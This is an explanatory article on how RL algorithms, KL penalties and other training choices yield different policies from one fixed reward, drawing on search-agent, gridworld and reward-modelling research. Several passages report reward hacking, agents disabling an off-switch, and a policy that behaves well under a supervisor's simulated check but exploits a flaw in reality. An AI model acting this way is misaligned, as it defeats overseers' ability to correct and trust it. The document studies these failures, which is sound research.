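# How the RL algorithm, regularisation and hyperparameters shape a policy when the reward is fixed

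## What is fixed and what is free when a policy is trained on a reward?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, a rule called the reward function (or reward) gives each action a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's way of choosing actions is its policy. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its policy is the probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. Developers use RL to make language models follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and operate tools. The reward only scores behaviour. A training procedure has to turn the scores into a policy, and two procedures can produce different policies from the same scores.

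In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba, to answer factual questions using a search engine. They compared three RL algorithms, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, with the same prompt template and the same reward. The reward was exact match, which is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. It does not depend on the number of searches. The table gives average accuracy and average searches per question for single-hop questions, which need only one looked-up fact, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

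| Algorithm | Single-hop accuracy | Single-hop searches | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.520 | 1.02 | 0.354 | 1.68 |
| PPO | 0.520 | 1.96 | 0.348 | 1.98 |
| GRPO | 0.512 | 1.03 | 0.355 | 1.84 |

On single-hop questions REINFORCE and PPO tie, and the PPO policy searches almost twice as often to get there.

The paper doesn't report the number of runs, the seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's random choices) or error bars, so it is safest to assume that each figure comes from one run. The gap in searches is large and consistent across the three single-hop datasets, with the PPO policy making 1.95 or 1.96 searches on each and the REINFORCE policy between 1.01 and 1.03. Chance in the choice of test questions doesn't explain this gap, but chance in training might, since a second PPO run could have settled on one search.

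The accuracy ranking is less reliable. Xu and colleagues put REINFORCE first overall, with 0.437 against 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO, but these averages are calculated in two different ways. The REINFORCE and GRPO figures are the midpoint between the single-hop and multi-hop averages, while the PPO figure is the mean over all seven datasets. Using the seven-dataset mean for all three gives 0.425 for REINFORCE and 0.422 for both GRPO and PPO. REINFORCE's lead mostly disappears, which makes this a clearer example of policies that score about the same but search differently.

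The runs also differed in more than the algorithm. PPO drew one response per question while the other two drew five, and the settings came from two earlier projects. The paper attributes PPO's extra searches to PPO's learned estimate of future reward, which it says fails to penalise redundant steps. It also presents REINFORCE's lack of an outside baseline as an advantage, but according to the appendix, REINFORCE uses the five responses to estimate a baseline. The paper's explanation for the measured difference in behaviour is still a guess.

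### The training loop and its vocabulary

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set-up that the 2026 comparison copies. In the sampling step, the program takes a question from the training set and the model starts to write. When the model writes a search query between two markers, the program runs the query, pastes the retrieved passages into the text and lets the model continue, until it gives a final answer or runs out of turns. The scoring step compares the final answer with the key. The updating step then changes the model's parameters slightly, making some of the sampled responses more likely and others less likely, and the next batch comes from the changed model. The 2026 comparison ran this loop for 600 steps.

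The nominal aim of the loop is to maximise the average reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. The policy enters this expression only through the average score of its responses. The responses also come from the policy itself, so in practice one that it never samples teaches it nothing.

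The advantage, the amount by which a response scored above or below a baseline, drives the update. Suppose the model answers one question five times. Three responses are right after one search, one is right after two searches, and one is wrong. If the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other four, each right response has a baseline of 0.75 and an advantage of +0.25, whether it used one search or two. The wrong response has an advantage of −1. The reward doesn't favour one search over two, but the update reinforces three one-search responses and only one two-search response, because the model already gave one-search answers more often.

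Most RL on language models begins with a model that already writes well. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, and developers can add a penalty for moving away from it. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the trained policy than under the reference. A policy that drops half of the reference's responses (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The measure is not symmetric. If the average is taken over the reference's responses instead, with the ratio inverted, the divergence is infinite, because the reference still gives responses that the trained policy never does.

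With a KL penalty, training maximises average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the KL coefficient. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.001 for REINFORCE and GRPO, so a divergence of 10 subtracts 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Many projects that train models to reason switch the penalty off, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

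Five ways of putting a reward or a set of preferences to work will keep coming up:

- REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, makes each sampled response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. (Its variant RLOO uses the baseline from the worked example, the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt.)
- PPO clips large changes in probability within one update, and usually trains a second network, the value function, to predict reward and serve as the baseline.
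- GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the value function by the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of responses to the same prompt.
- DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.
- Best-of-N trains nothing: it draws N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

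It is not settled which RL algorithm suits search agents best, and any general ranking probably reflects a single set-up. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster but later collapsed, while PPO stayed stable, and that their final training rewards were comparable. The 2025 *ReSeek* paper, which presents a framework for search agents that correct their own mistakes, reports the opposite result on stability, with PPO policies degrading abruptly after an early phase of learning and GRPO policies improving steadily. The order also differed within the original *Search-R1* experiments on the 7B model. PPO scored 0.431 and GRPO 0.350 when training started from the base model, but PPO scored 0.385 and GRPO 0.396 when it started from the version already tuned to follow instructions.

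### The score and what the designers wanted

Exact match stands in for correctness. Xu and colleagues print a sample question about when the first Curious George book came out. The answer key gives 1939, but the Wikipedia passage the search engine returned gives 1941, so a policy that faithfully reports what it found scores zero. The score used in training is called the proxy reward, and what the designers wanted is the intended objective. When an experiment can measure the intended objective, that measurement is called the gold reward.

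A verifiable reward is one computed by an automatic check, such as matching a known answer or running software tests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such rewards are often proxies too, because checks on mathematics typically ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and tests of code are always incomplete.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines this precisely for code. One set of tests gives the proxy reward $R$ during training, and a better set that training never uses gives the gold reward $R^*$. A solution counts as a hack when $R$ is at or above one threshold and $R^*$ is at or below another. Over-optimisation is the related stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while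 performance on the intended objective falls.

### What the reward leaves open

Fix the reward, and a developer still has to settle at least the following.

- The algorithm, with its baseline and its limits on each update.
- The penalty: how large β is, and whether there is a penalty at all.
- Exploration, meaning which responses the policy tries often enough to learn from. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on text versions of small grid worlds that have a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models were competent from the start, and they locked into strategies that paid early before they had tried the safer ones.
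- Training length. In a PPO run by Jin and colleagues, responses shortened sharply over the first 100 steps and then grew again as the model learned to search more. Stop that run at step 100 and the same reward has produced a terse policy.
- The seed.
- The code. Retrieved passages sit in the middle of the model's own text, and a programmer has to decide whether the update applies to them as well. Leaving them out raised average accuracy from 0.343 to 0.431 in the *Search-R1* experiments, with the same reward, model and algorithm.

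Together these choices make up the optimiser, which here means everything that turns a reward into a policy. The narrower rule that converts a gradient into new parameter values, such as Adam, is called the gradient method. The policy that a given optimiser produces from a given reward is called the induced policy.

The starting model and the prompt are not part of the optimiser, but they too can vary while the reward stays fixed. With PPO and an exact-match reward held constant, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422 by removing the instruction to reason before each action. The 0.403 came from their attempt to reproduce *Search-R1*, whose best 7B result was 0.431, and they say they could not fully match the published results. This shortfall of 0.028 is several times the accuracy gap between the three algorithms they compared, so their experiments may not be able to resolve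 differences as small as that gap.

Shang and colleagues reach a similar view from theory. They find that how well a proxy reward works depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm, not just on how far the reward is from the intended objective. In a simplified model of policy-gradient training, they prove that probability can shift towards responses with middling reward, stalling progress for an arbitrarily long time. The same reward can therefore produce a good policy from one starting point and, within any realistic training time, a mediocre one from another.

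### How policies trained on one reward can differ

Policies trained on the same reward can differ in how much reward they obtain, in how well they meet the intended objective, and in behaviour that neither of these captures. Conflating these differences causes a good deal of confusion about what "RL taught the model".

A difference in the amount of reward obtained is the easiest kind to explain. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, Xu and colleagues found that every algorithm produced a policy that searches exactly once, however hard the question. The policies still differed in accuracy, which is what the reward measures, with 0.328 for REINFORCE and 0.297 for PPO. (Again, nothing indicates more than one run each.) The 2025 paper on *R-Search*, another framework for search agents, also reports that GRPO reached a higher reward than PPO. Gaps like these appear in the training log, but they are little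 help in judging whether the reward was a good one.

Policies can also earn the same proxy reward but differ on the intended objective. For example, two coding models might pass every test used in training, one by writing general programs and the other by hard-coding the expected outputs. They look the same in the training log, so distinguishing them requires a gold measurement. It is harder here to attribute the result to either the reward or the optimiser, because the reward function rewarded the hack and the optimiser influenced whether the policy found it. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden objective.

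Some behaviour affects neither measure, such as running a second search on a question that one search can answer. The same is often true of mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on one or a few responses although others score just as high. Researchers will find such differences only if they look for them, as Xu and colleagues did when they counted searches.

Whether a difference between policies is a failure to meet the intended objective or just something nothing measures depends on what the designers wanted, and designers do not always know. If they wanted answers that took few searches, the PPO policy's 1.96 searches are a shortfall, and the reward was at fault for not penalising searches. *AutoSearch* (2026) describes a system whose reward includes a term for search efficiency, and there GRPO generally used similar or slightly fewer search steps than PPO. The systems differ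 in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but one would expect this pattern if the choice of optimiser most affects behaviour that the reward does not measure.

Exact match does not directly reward the PPO policy's double-checking or the REINFORCE policy's economy, though someone who saw only one of the policies might conclude that it did. Some of the searching surely does come from the reward, since the REINFORCE policy averaged 1.02 searches on single-hop questions and 1.68 on multi-hop ones, where a second search is often the only way to reach a right answer. The number of searches therefore reflects both the reward and the optimiser, as does nearly everything a trained model does. When does a model's behaviour reflect the reward rather than the optimiser?

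## Does a reward function determine one best policy?

A reward function often doesn't determine one best policy. Several policies can tie for the highest score, and the ranking can depend on how the developer adds up rewards over time. Some algorithms also converge, even with unlimited data, on policies that don't maximise reward. Imperfect training causes further differences between policies, for example when a run ends too early or never tries the better strategy, but fixing it wouldn't remove the others.

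### Ties

An optimal policy is one whose expected total reward no other policy can beat. Under the exact-match reward of the search experiments, a policy that answers every question correctly after one search is optimal, and so is one that answers every question correctly after two. Any mixture of the two is optimal as well, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. (A KL penalty removes such ties, because the penalised objective has a unique optimum. Without a penalty, the course of training settles which of the tied responses wins.)

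Policies that earn the same reward can differ completely on the intended objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each with a visible reward and a hidden performance function that serves as the gold reward. In the boat race environment, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns just as much as sailing round the track, and both of the algorithms trained in the paper ended up doing this. The reward is at fault for scoring the two behaviours equally, but because it does, it can't explain why training produced one rather than the other.

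### The discount factor

A reward function scores single steps, so calculating a total requires a rule for adding up the scores. The usual rule multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ can change the optimal policy even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 immediately and another gives 15 five steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth $15 \times 0.9^5 \approx 8.9$, so the optimal policy takes the immediate reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth about 14.3, so the optimal policy takes the later one. The two options tie at a $\gamma$ of about 0.92.

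Formally, the discount factor $\gamma$ is part of the decision problem, as the reward is. In practice, it can also be a training setting. Leike and colleagues defined their environments without discounting but trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ to keep the estimates of future reward from diverging. The agents therefore optimised a slightly different total reward from the one the environments define.

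### Two algorithms at the edge of a cliff

The best-known example of two algorithms learning different behaviour from one reward is Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking grid. In the version coded in *Numerical Computing with Python*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and the goal is in the bottom-right corner, with a cliff along the ten cells between them. Every step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the best route is the shortest one that avoids the cliff. It takes 13 steps, with one up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down. A detour along the top row takes 17.

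During training, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but 10% of the time it moves at random to discover alternatives. Under these conditions, the algorithm Q-learning learns the 13-step path along the edge, while another algorithm, Sarsa, learns the 17-step path.

Both algorithms keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ (here, a cell of the grid). After each step, they move the entry for the action just taken towards a new estimate. If the agent took action $A$ in state $S$, received reward $R$ and landed in state $S'$, Q-learning makes the update

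$$Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_a Q(S',a)-Q(S,A)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Sarsa makes the update

$$Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')-Q(S,A)\right],$$

where $A'$ is the action that the agent takes next, random moves included. The rules differ in one term. Q-learning assumes that the agent will do the best thing from $S'$ onwards, while Sarsa uses what it does.

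At one cell on the edge, the best action is worth −10 and stepping off the cliff is worth about −113. Q-learning's estimate for the cell is −10. A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so the agent steps off the cliff from this cell 2.5% of the time. If we ignore the smaller cost of the other random moves, Sarsa's estimate averages about $0.975 \times (-10) + 0.025 \times (-113)$, or −12.6. A similar loss builds up in every cell along the edge.

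Each algorithm's path is best under different conditions. An agent that walks past ten cliff cells with a 2.5% chance of falling at each has about a 22% chance of falling at least once. It therefore loses about 22 points on average to falls, while the edge path saves only 4. Sarsa's path earns more per attempt while the random moves continue, but Q-learning's path is better if they stop after training. The reward does not specify whether the agent will keep moving at random, so it does not determine which policy is best.

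As the rate of random moves falls towards zero, $A'$ is more and more often the best action in $S'$, so the two update rules become the same and both algorithms converge on the edge path.

If the exploration rate is fixed, the policy that Sarsa treats as optimal can change when that rate crosses some threshold. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives the values Sarsa reaches in another small grid with a dangerous region. With 20% random moves, going right from the starting state is worth 9.27 and going up is worth 7.9, so Sarsa goes right. With 10%, right is worth 13.04 and up is worth 13.95, so it goes up. Q-learning prefers up whatever the exploration rate, by 23.28 to 19.48.

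### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Random exploration is one way the action that reaches the environment can differ from the one the policy would have chosen. A supervisor may also override a dangerous action, or a robot's motor may fail. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out what several algorithms learn under these conditions.

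The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, a reward and a discount factor. Langlois and Everitt add a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. In their modified-action decision process, it can be any distribution over actions and can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who first checks how the policy would behave in other states.

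Langlois and Everitt consider three of the objectives that RL algorithms use:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward and ignores how that total comes about. Evolution strategies, which try out variations on a policy and move towards those that score well, work like this.
- Bellman optimality looks for values that are consistent with taking the best action at every later step. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. This is what Q-learning solves.
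- The policy-value objective looks for a policy that always takes the best action according to its own values, where those values assume that the same policy will continue. Sarsa is based on this idea.

In an ordinary decision process, all three objectives lead to optimal policies. When the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, the policy-value objective becomes ambiguous, because the next action in the update could be either the one the policy chose or the one the environment received. Langlois and Everitt call these versions virtual and empirical, respectively, and prove a proposition about each objective.

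A policy satisfies reward maximisation exactly when it is optimal in the modified process, which includes the overrides. A policy satisfies Bellman optimality, or the virtual policy-value objective, exactly when it is optimal in the underlying process without overrides, even though all its training data came from the modified process. Under the empirical policy-value objective, the values are correct for the policy as executed, so they account for overrides at later steps, but the policy still picks each action as if that action were certain to go through.

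The empirical objective may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where an override occurs only if the policy picks a certain action with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action looks best, so the policy should pick it more often. At probability 1, the override applies and the action looks bad. No policy is optimal under the action values it produces, so training has no well-defined endpoint.

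These propositions describe solutions, and a learning algorithm might not find them. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the optimal values of the underlying process if every action is executed infinitely often in every state (virtual Sarsa must also phase out its random moves). Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions if a solution exists. The proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, not to neural networks.

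To test the theory, they built an environment in which an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The environment reverses this choice 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. The table lists the learned policies and the expected reward of each, calculated from these numbers.

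| Algorithm | First choice | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its 10-million-step training runs, so chance doesn't explain the differences between algorithms. A policy that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8, well above what three of the four algorithms achieved.

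Q-learning keeps failing because, when the supervisor forces an abort, it records the −3 penalty against aborting, the action that the environment received. It updates its value for exploiting in reality only when an exploit gets past the supervisor. This happens occasionally because the policy still makes random moves in the simulated check, and each time the recorded reward is 3. The three value-based algorithms began with the honest policy and earned close to 2 only because the code broke ties between equal values in a fixed order, and more training then made them worse.

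The evolution strategy found the policy with the most reward, which is what people usually imagine RL does. That policy behaves well in the supervisor's simulation but exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable because they exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor can see that the reward is wrong.

In a further experiment, which includes REINFORCE, the agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tends to execute the actions to which the policy gives *low* probability. The evolution strategy learned to put 65% of its probability on the action worth −1, and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0, and had the lowest average, −0.54. Although REINFORCE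 in theory maximises expected reward, it probably failed to match the evolution strategy because its update formula assumes that the executed actions come from the policy. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

### The off-switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* had already found this kind of split with neural networks. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, and Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, for 1 million steps in each environment. They used 20 seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C occasionally collapsed. The results therefore come from runs that went reasonably well and are weak evidence of how often training fails.

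In the off-switch environment, the agent's path to the goal passes through a cell where a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. Pressing it gives the highest expected reward, but the designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't.

In the whisky environment, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update, it learned to walk around the flask. Only the update rule changed, so this is a cleaner comparison than A2C against Rainbow, which differ in many ways.

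They explained the result by the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa or A2C, learns the value of the policy it is following, including that policy's flaws. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, learns about the best policy regardless of which policy it is following. Rainbow drinks the whisky because its value estimates are calculated as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards.

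Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. They ran their own algorithms on slightly altered versions of both environments. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since its update draws the next action from the current policy, but like Q-learning, it left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The paper gives the number of runs as both 10 and 15, and their length as both 10 million and 100 million steps, but it reports the same final behaviour in every run of a given algorithm. The behaviour depends on the objective that the algorithm satisfies in the limit, and in particular on whether its values account for the override.

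None of the four algorithms did what the designers wanted in both environments. An algorithm that accounts for overrides avoids the whisky but also disables the switch, while one that ignores them leaves the switch alone but drinks the whisky. A designer can get around this by deciding how to record each event. If the data records the action the agent chose instead of the one that replaced it, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. In earlier work by Leike and colleagues, Rainbow ignored the off-switch only after they changed the update to use the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

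Rainbow normally updates its values using the rewards from several consecutive steps, but Leike and colleagues reduced this to one. They report that with three steps the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, presumably because the update then includes some of the stumbling that follows. Changing a hyperparameter can therefore reverse the behaviour as thoroughly as changing the algorithm.

It also matters which policies an algorithm can represent. In one environment, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the best policy is to choose at random. A2C, which learns a probability for each action, came close to the optimum. Rainbow, which picks a single best action in each state, learned to walk into a wall until an exploratory move sent it to one side or the other. This worked only until the exploration faded.

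The choice of algorithm does not always change the outcome. In four of the environments, including the boat race, A2C and Rainbow learned the same misbehaviour. In the other three, both agents took a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present, pushed a box where they could not retrieve it, and put a bucket over their heads so that every tomato plant looked watered. Both algorithms learned the shortcut and the bucket trick because these earned more reward than the intended behaviour. The algorithms learned different behaviour in environments where something could stop a chosen action from having its usual effect.

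### From the policy back to the reward

Different rewards can also lead to the same policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart, even from a perfectly observed policy. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning the data narrow it down to a set of possible rewards.

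The simplest change that leaves the optimal policies alone is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. A less obvious one is potential shaping. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, the extra terms add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. On the cliff grid, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the goal, counting straight across the cliff, so it is −11 at the starting cell. The reward is now 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The 13-step edge path totals −2 instead of −13, and the 17-step path totals −6 instead of −17, so the edge path is still better by 4.

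The boat race shows what goes wrong when extra rewards lack this form. Leike and colleagues point out that its arrow-tile reward is not potential-shaped. If stepping backwards off a tile took away the 3 points earned by stepping onto it, the boat would gain nothing from the arrows by moving back and forth.

Rewards can also vary with the state that an action happens to lead to. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case and a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B have the same average, so they support the same policies. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It is harmless until the environment changes. If A becomes 90% likely, the average is still 1 under the first reward but rises to 1.8 under the second, and a rival action that pays 1.5 is now better under one and worse under the other. They prove that this problem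 is severe. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can give an action any average value at all. (The result requires rewards that depend on the next state.)

How much an observer can infer about a reward from a policy depends on what they assume about the optimiser. If they assume the policy is optimal and uses every optimal action when there are ties, they can identify the reward only up to changes that keep the same best actions in each state. They can't tell how much better those actions are, since cliff penalties of 10 and 10,000, for example, both give the 13-step path.

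Now suppose the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(k\,A_\star(s,a)\right).$$

Here $A_\star(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ minus the value of the best available action, so it is zero or negative, and $k$ sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that this policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Rescaling the reward now changes the policy, because how often the policy takes a worse action depends on how much worse that action is. With $k = 1$ and two actions whose values differ by 1 point, the policy takes the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the reward raises that to 88%.

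Only someone who knows $k$ has this extra information. Doubling $k$ while leaving the reward unchanged also gives 88%. An observer who sees the policy become more deterministic cannot tell whether the reward or $k$ increased, because only their product affects behaviour.

A wrong assumption about how an agent chooses its actions misleads an observer more than a vague one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results require data from the process the observer assumes, and that real demonstrators are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If an observer saw Sarsa's 17-step route and assumed it was the best path for an agent that never moves at random, they would have to infer a penalty for walking near the edge, which the reward doesn't contain. The Q-learning agent in the simulation experiment would mislead the same observer even more. It repeatedly enters reality and the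 supervisor makes it abort, so an observer who assumed it was maximising reward would conclude that aborting is highly rewarded.

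## How does the KL penalty change the policy a reward produces?

A KL penalty changes which policy is best, as well as breaking ties between equally good policies. If extreme rewards are rare enough, the formula for the new optimum takes a few lines to derive.

### Tilting the reference

For a single prompt, write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ under the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for its probability under the reference. The penalised objective is

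$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

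$Z$ doesn't depend on the trained policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls it the reward-tilted reference. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (DPO also starts from this formula.)

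Comparing two responses makes $Z$ cancel. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build most of their analysis on the resulting rule:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because the policy depends on the rewards only through their differences, divided by β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.01 means very little without the scale of the reward.

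Small KL coefficients also allow the policy to move much further from the reference than any training run takes it. At β = 0.001, the value Xu and colleagues used for their search agents, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better one over the other by about $2.7\times10^{43}$. With β this small, the formula gives the policy that training moves towards, and the other parts of the optimiser determine how close it gets.

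### One reward, three favourite responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The formula gives these optimal policies:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
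| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |

Each coefficient makes a different response the most likely. As β falls, the most likely response changes from A to B at about 1.13, and from B to C at about 0.59. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar change in a simulation with two good regions, one worth 0.75 and the other, rarer under the reference, worth 1.0. They used the rule to predict a switch at a β of 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

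Now suppose C is an exploit that the reward model overrates. The designers would give it a gold reward of −1, but they agree with the reward model about A and B. The average gold reward is 0.28 under the reference, 0.35 at both β = 2 and β = 1, and −0.28 at β = 0.5. It peaks at about 0.37 when β is roughly 1.35. As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward rises and then falls. This is over-optimisation, with β varied instead of the usual training time.

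If C is instead a rare answer that really is worth 3, then β = 0.5 is the best of the three settings and β = 2 suppresses a good answer. The formula gives the same policy in both cases. It keeps C's probability low because the reference rarely produces C, and rarity is at best a rough sign that the reward is wrong. The example also shows that a well-behaved policy is weak evidence of a correct reward. A developer who trained only at β = 2 would see the exploit in 4% of responses and might well conclude that the reward was sound.

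### When extreme errors aren't rare enough

The protection in the example depends on reward errors being reachable only with a large KL divergence from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this holds in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a network trained on people's preferences between responses. The paper treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and examines what a KL penalty guarantees.

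The effect of the KL penalty depends on how quickly the chance of a very high reward under the reference policy shrinks as the reward rises. If that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the reward distribution is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and still have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

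The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds more than 10 to the average reward, at a divergence of about 0.08. Higher thresholds need even less divergence. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, at a divergence of only about 0.00015. With an exponential tail, adding 10 in this way takes a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

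The tilting formula breaks down in the heavy-tailed case, since $Z$ is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. If the extreme scores come from errors and true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can have enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They expect true utility to end up near its starting level even when training holds the KL divergence at a fixed finite value, as some projects do by adjusting β.

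They also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the optimal policy's expected utility without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. The exploit C illustrates how, because its high score and low value occur together.

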